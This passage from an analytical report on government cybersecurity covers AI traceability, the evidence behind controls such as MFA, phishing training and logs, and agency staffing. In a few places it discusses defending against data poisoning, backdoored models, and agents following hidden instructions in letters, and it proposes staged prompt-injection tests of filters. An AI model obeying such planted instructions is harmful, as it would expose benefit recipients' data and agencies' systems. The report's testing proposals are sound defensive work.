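Cybersecurity and traceability together rate "partial" because the policies are strong on the first and weak on the second. They clearly require an office to plan security for the system's whole life, reassess its supply chain and development tools, and keep testing. But they don't clearly require a record that links each released version to the exact data, training settings, weights, software components and configuration behind it. Without one, if the targeting system began to pick the wrong targets, the office might be unable to tell whether someone had exploited a bug, poisoned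 the data, altered the model or compromised a component. It might also not know which earlier version was safe to restore. For the flight planner, the office could normally answer these questions using ordinary version control.

Lugo and Davis recommend a separate track for AI within the pathway, with required content such as an annex on training data. This seems reasonable, since much of the missing guidance already exists in supplementary documents that a busy office may never find.

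The author with defence acquisition experience assigned all the ratings alone, so nobody knows whether a second analyst would have agreed. The main set of documents dates from November 2025, before NSPM-11 called for new baseline practices. The study also covers only planning. Lugo and Davis explain that judging real programmes would take years and require internal documents that outsiders may not get.

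Reading a policy can't show what offices do. A good engineer may keep a complete record of every model version even though no rule requires it. An office may also ignore a clear rule, as USDA did when it put most of its AI into use without the required authorisation.

### Does compliance reduce harm?

In *Administration of USDA's Information Technology Regulations and Policies* (2026), USDA OIG also concluded that the department's IT security directives were not relevant or effective enough against recent threats, partly because officials did not update them consistently. An office could therefore have followed every directive and still been exposed to those threats.

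There is some good evidence that ordinary access controls help. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft studied the company's business accounts and estimated that multifactor authentication cut the risk of compromise by more than 99%, and by almost as much for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. Microsoft sells the product, and customers who turn it on may be more careful in other ways, but that is unlikely to explain all of an effect this large. The benefit should extend to the people who administer an AI system. Multifactor authentication wouldn't have protected the LiteLLM master key, which worked without a person logging in, and it doesn't stop an agent from following a hidden instruction under a valid login.

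Staff training has a weaker record. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system. Over eight months the employees received simulated phishing emails, and most of those who fell for one got training. Their failure rate was less than two percentage points below that of the untrained group. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory yearly course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Yet ASD counts yearly training as progress, and 87% of Australian federal bodies now provide it. A high rate of yearly training is weak evidence of security, though other kinds of training, such as teaching an administrator to configure a retrieval filter, may still be useful.

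The best case for logs comes from a 2023 break-in, in which hackers linked to China read unclassified email at several US government bodies. The State Department noticed first, through an alert it had written for unusual access to mailboxes, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The alert relied on a more detailed type of log that the department had paid for and that customers on cheaper plans didn't have. The hackers had already taken tens of thousands of the department's emails, but the alert led to the end of an intrusion that other victims had missed.

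The case for inventories and supplier checks relies more on reasoning than on results. An AIBOM should help an agency remove a bad version of LiteLLM sooner, but researchers would have to compare agencies with and without one to find out how much sooner. Incident reviews are of limited help. CERT-EU found no sign that the people who attacked the European Commission had moved into other cloud accounts, but good separation between accounts may have stopped them or they may never have tried.

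### Why the evidence is thin

Few incidents become public in any detail. In Australia, only 35% of federal bodies told ASD that they report at least half of their incidents to it, though many of the unreported incidents may be too minor to require a report. Services Australia, the country's benefits agency, processed 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. In January 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security ended the work of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had produced the account of the State Department's logs, by dismissing its members.

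Secrecy also hides successes. An intelligence agency that caught a backdoored model would have good reason to keep quiet, because the attacker would learn from an announcement which check had worked.

The incident totals that governments publish can't show whether the rules work, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the controls. ASD responded to 1,524 incidents in the year to June 2026, up from 1,253, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). Those aimed at federal agencies or critical infrastructure rose from 461 to 576. The increase followed a year in which more agencies had reached Maturity Level 2 of the Essential Eight, but that doesn't mean the controls failed. Attackers were also using AI to find flaws faster, and ASD was issuing almost 80% more warnings of possible malicious activity, which probably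 brought more incidents to light.

Properly testing whether a security control works means comparing agencies that have it with similar agencies that don't, and there are too few agencies for that. Australia, for example, has 194 federal bodies. Suppose 2% of agencies suffer a serious AI breach each year and a new control would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 agencies with the control and 2,300 without it for a year.

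Staged attacks are a more practical way to learn whether a safeguard works. The benefits agency could introduce a new filter in a random half of its offices and run test letters containing hidden instructions through the assistant in every office. If the instructions worked 20% of the time without the filter and 10% with it, about 200 letters in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A real attacker would adapt to the filter, but the agency would still learn more in a month than from years of waiting for breaches.

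### Staff, money and automated checks

Many agencies know what they should fix but lack the people or money to do it. Britain's National Audit Office found that one in three government cyber security roles was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. In ASD's survey, 91% of federal bodies had planned work to improve their security, but about one in six of those had no funding for it. Old technology had made the Essential Eight harder to implement for 59% of bodies, and they said they kept it mainly because they lacked dedicated funding or a workable replacement.

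Agencies sometimes receive more funding after a poor cybersecurity assessment. Australia's Department of Parliamentary Services had not fully implemented the Essential Eight, and its substitute measures did not cover the whole risk. It received extra funds in the 2026–27 budget to improve critical systems, according to techpartner.news' *ANAO finds weaknesses in Department of Parliamentary Services’ cybersecurity posture*.

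In the United States, CISA lost about a third of its staff during 2025, from around 3,400 people to 2,400. The loss of experienced people probably affects checking whether agencies comply and helping them respond to break-ins more than it affects writing directives, since a directive takes the same effort to write however many agencies struggle with it.

Supporters of a smaller workforce reply that software can do much of the checking, and for some checks they are right. In 2024–25 ASD carried out 478 targeted scans for critical flaws, while its specialists completed only seven full assessments of agencies' security. Scans can also correct agencies' mistaken beliefs about their own security. The measured share of government web servers with good encryption fell slightly that year, mostly because ASD had got better at finding badly configured ones.

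But ASD's scans cover only what is visible from the internet, such as email and website settings. They can't detect whether an assistant shows fraud files to caseworkers, or whether anyone asked a supplier which people could edit its training data. An agency could automate some of these checks from the inside, for example by repeating the test with a planted fraud file every night, but someone would still have to fix the filter when the test failed.

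ANAO reports that an early analysis found the health department's fraud model effective, and that the model contributed to eight potential cases worth an estimated A$5.2 million. The department stopped using it in December 2025 because staff could not keep up with the cases it flagged, and it did not weigh the costs and benefits first. An agency would probably also stop using a security scanner that produced more alerts than its staff could investigate.

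USDA faces a similar limit. If each missing authorisation took one specialist three weeks, clearing all 73 would take nearly five years of that person's work. The department could reduce that work by authorising a shared platform once for all uses that run on it, and by using software to collect routine evidence. Its few specialists could then spend the full three weeks on each system that decides who gets a payment or a loan.
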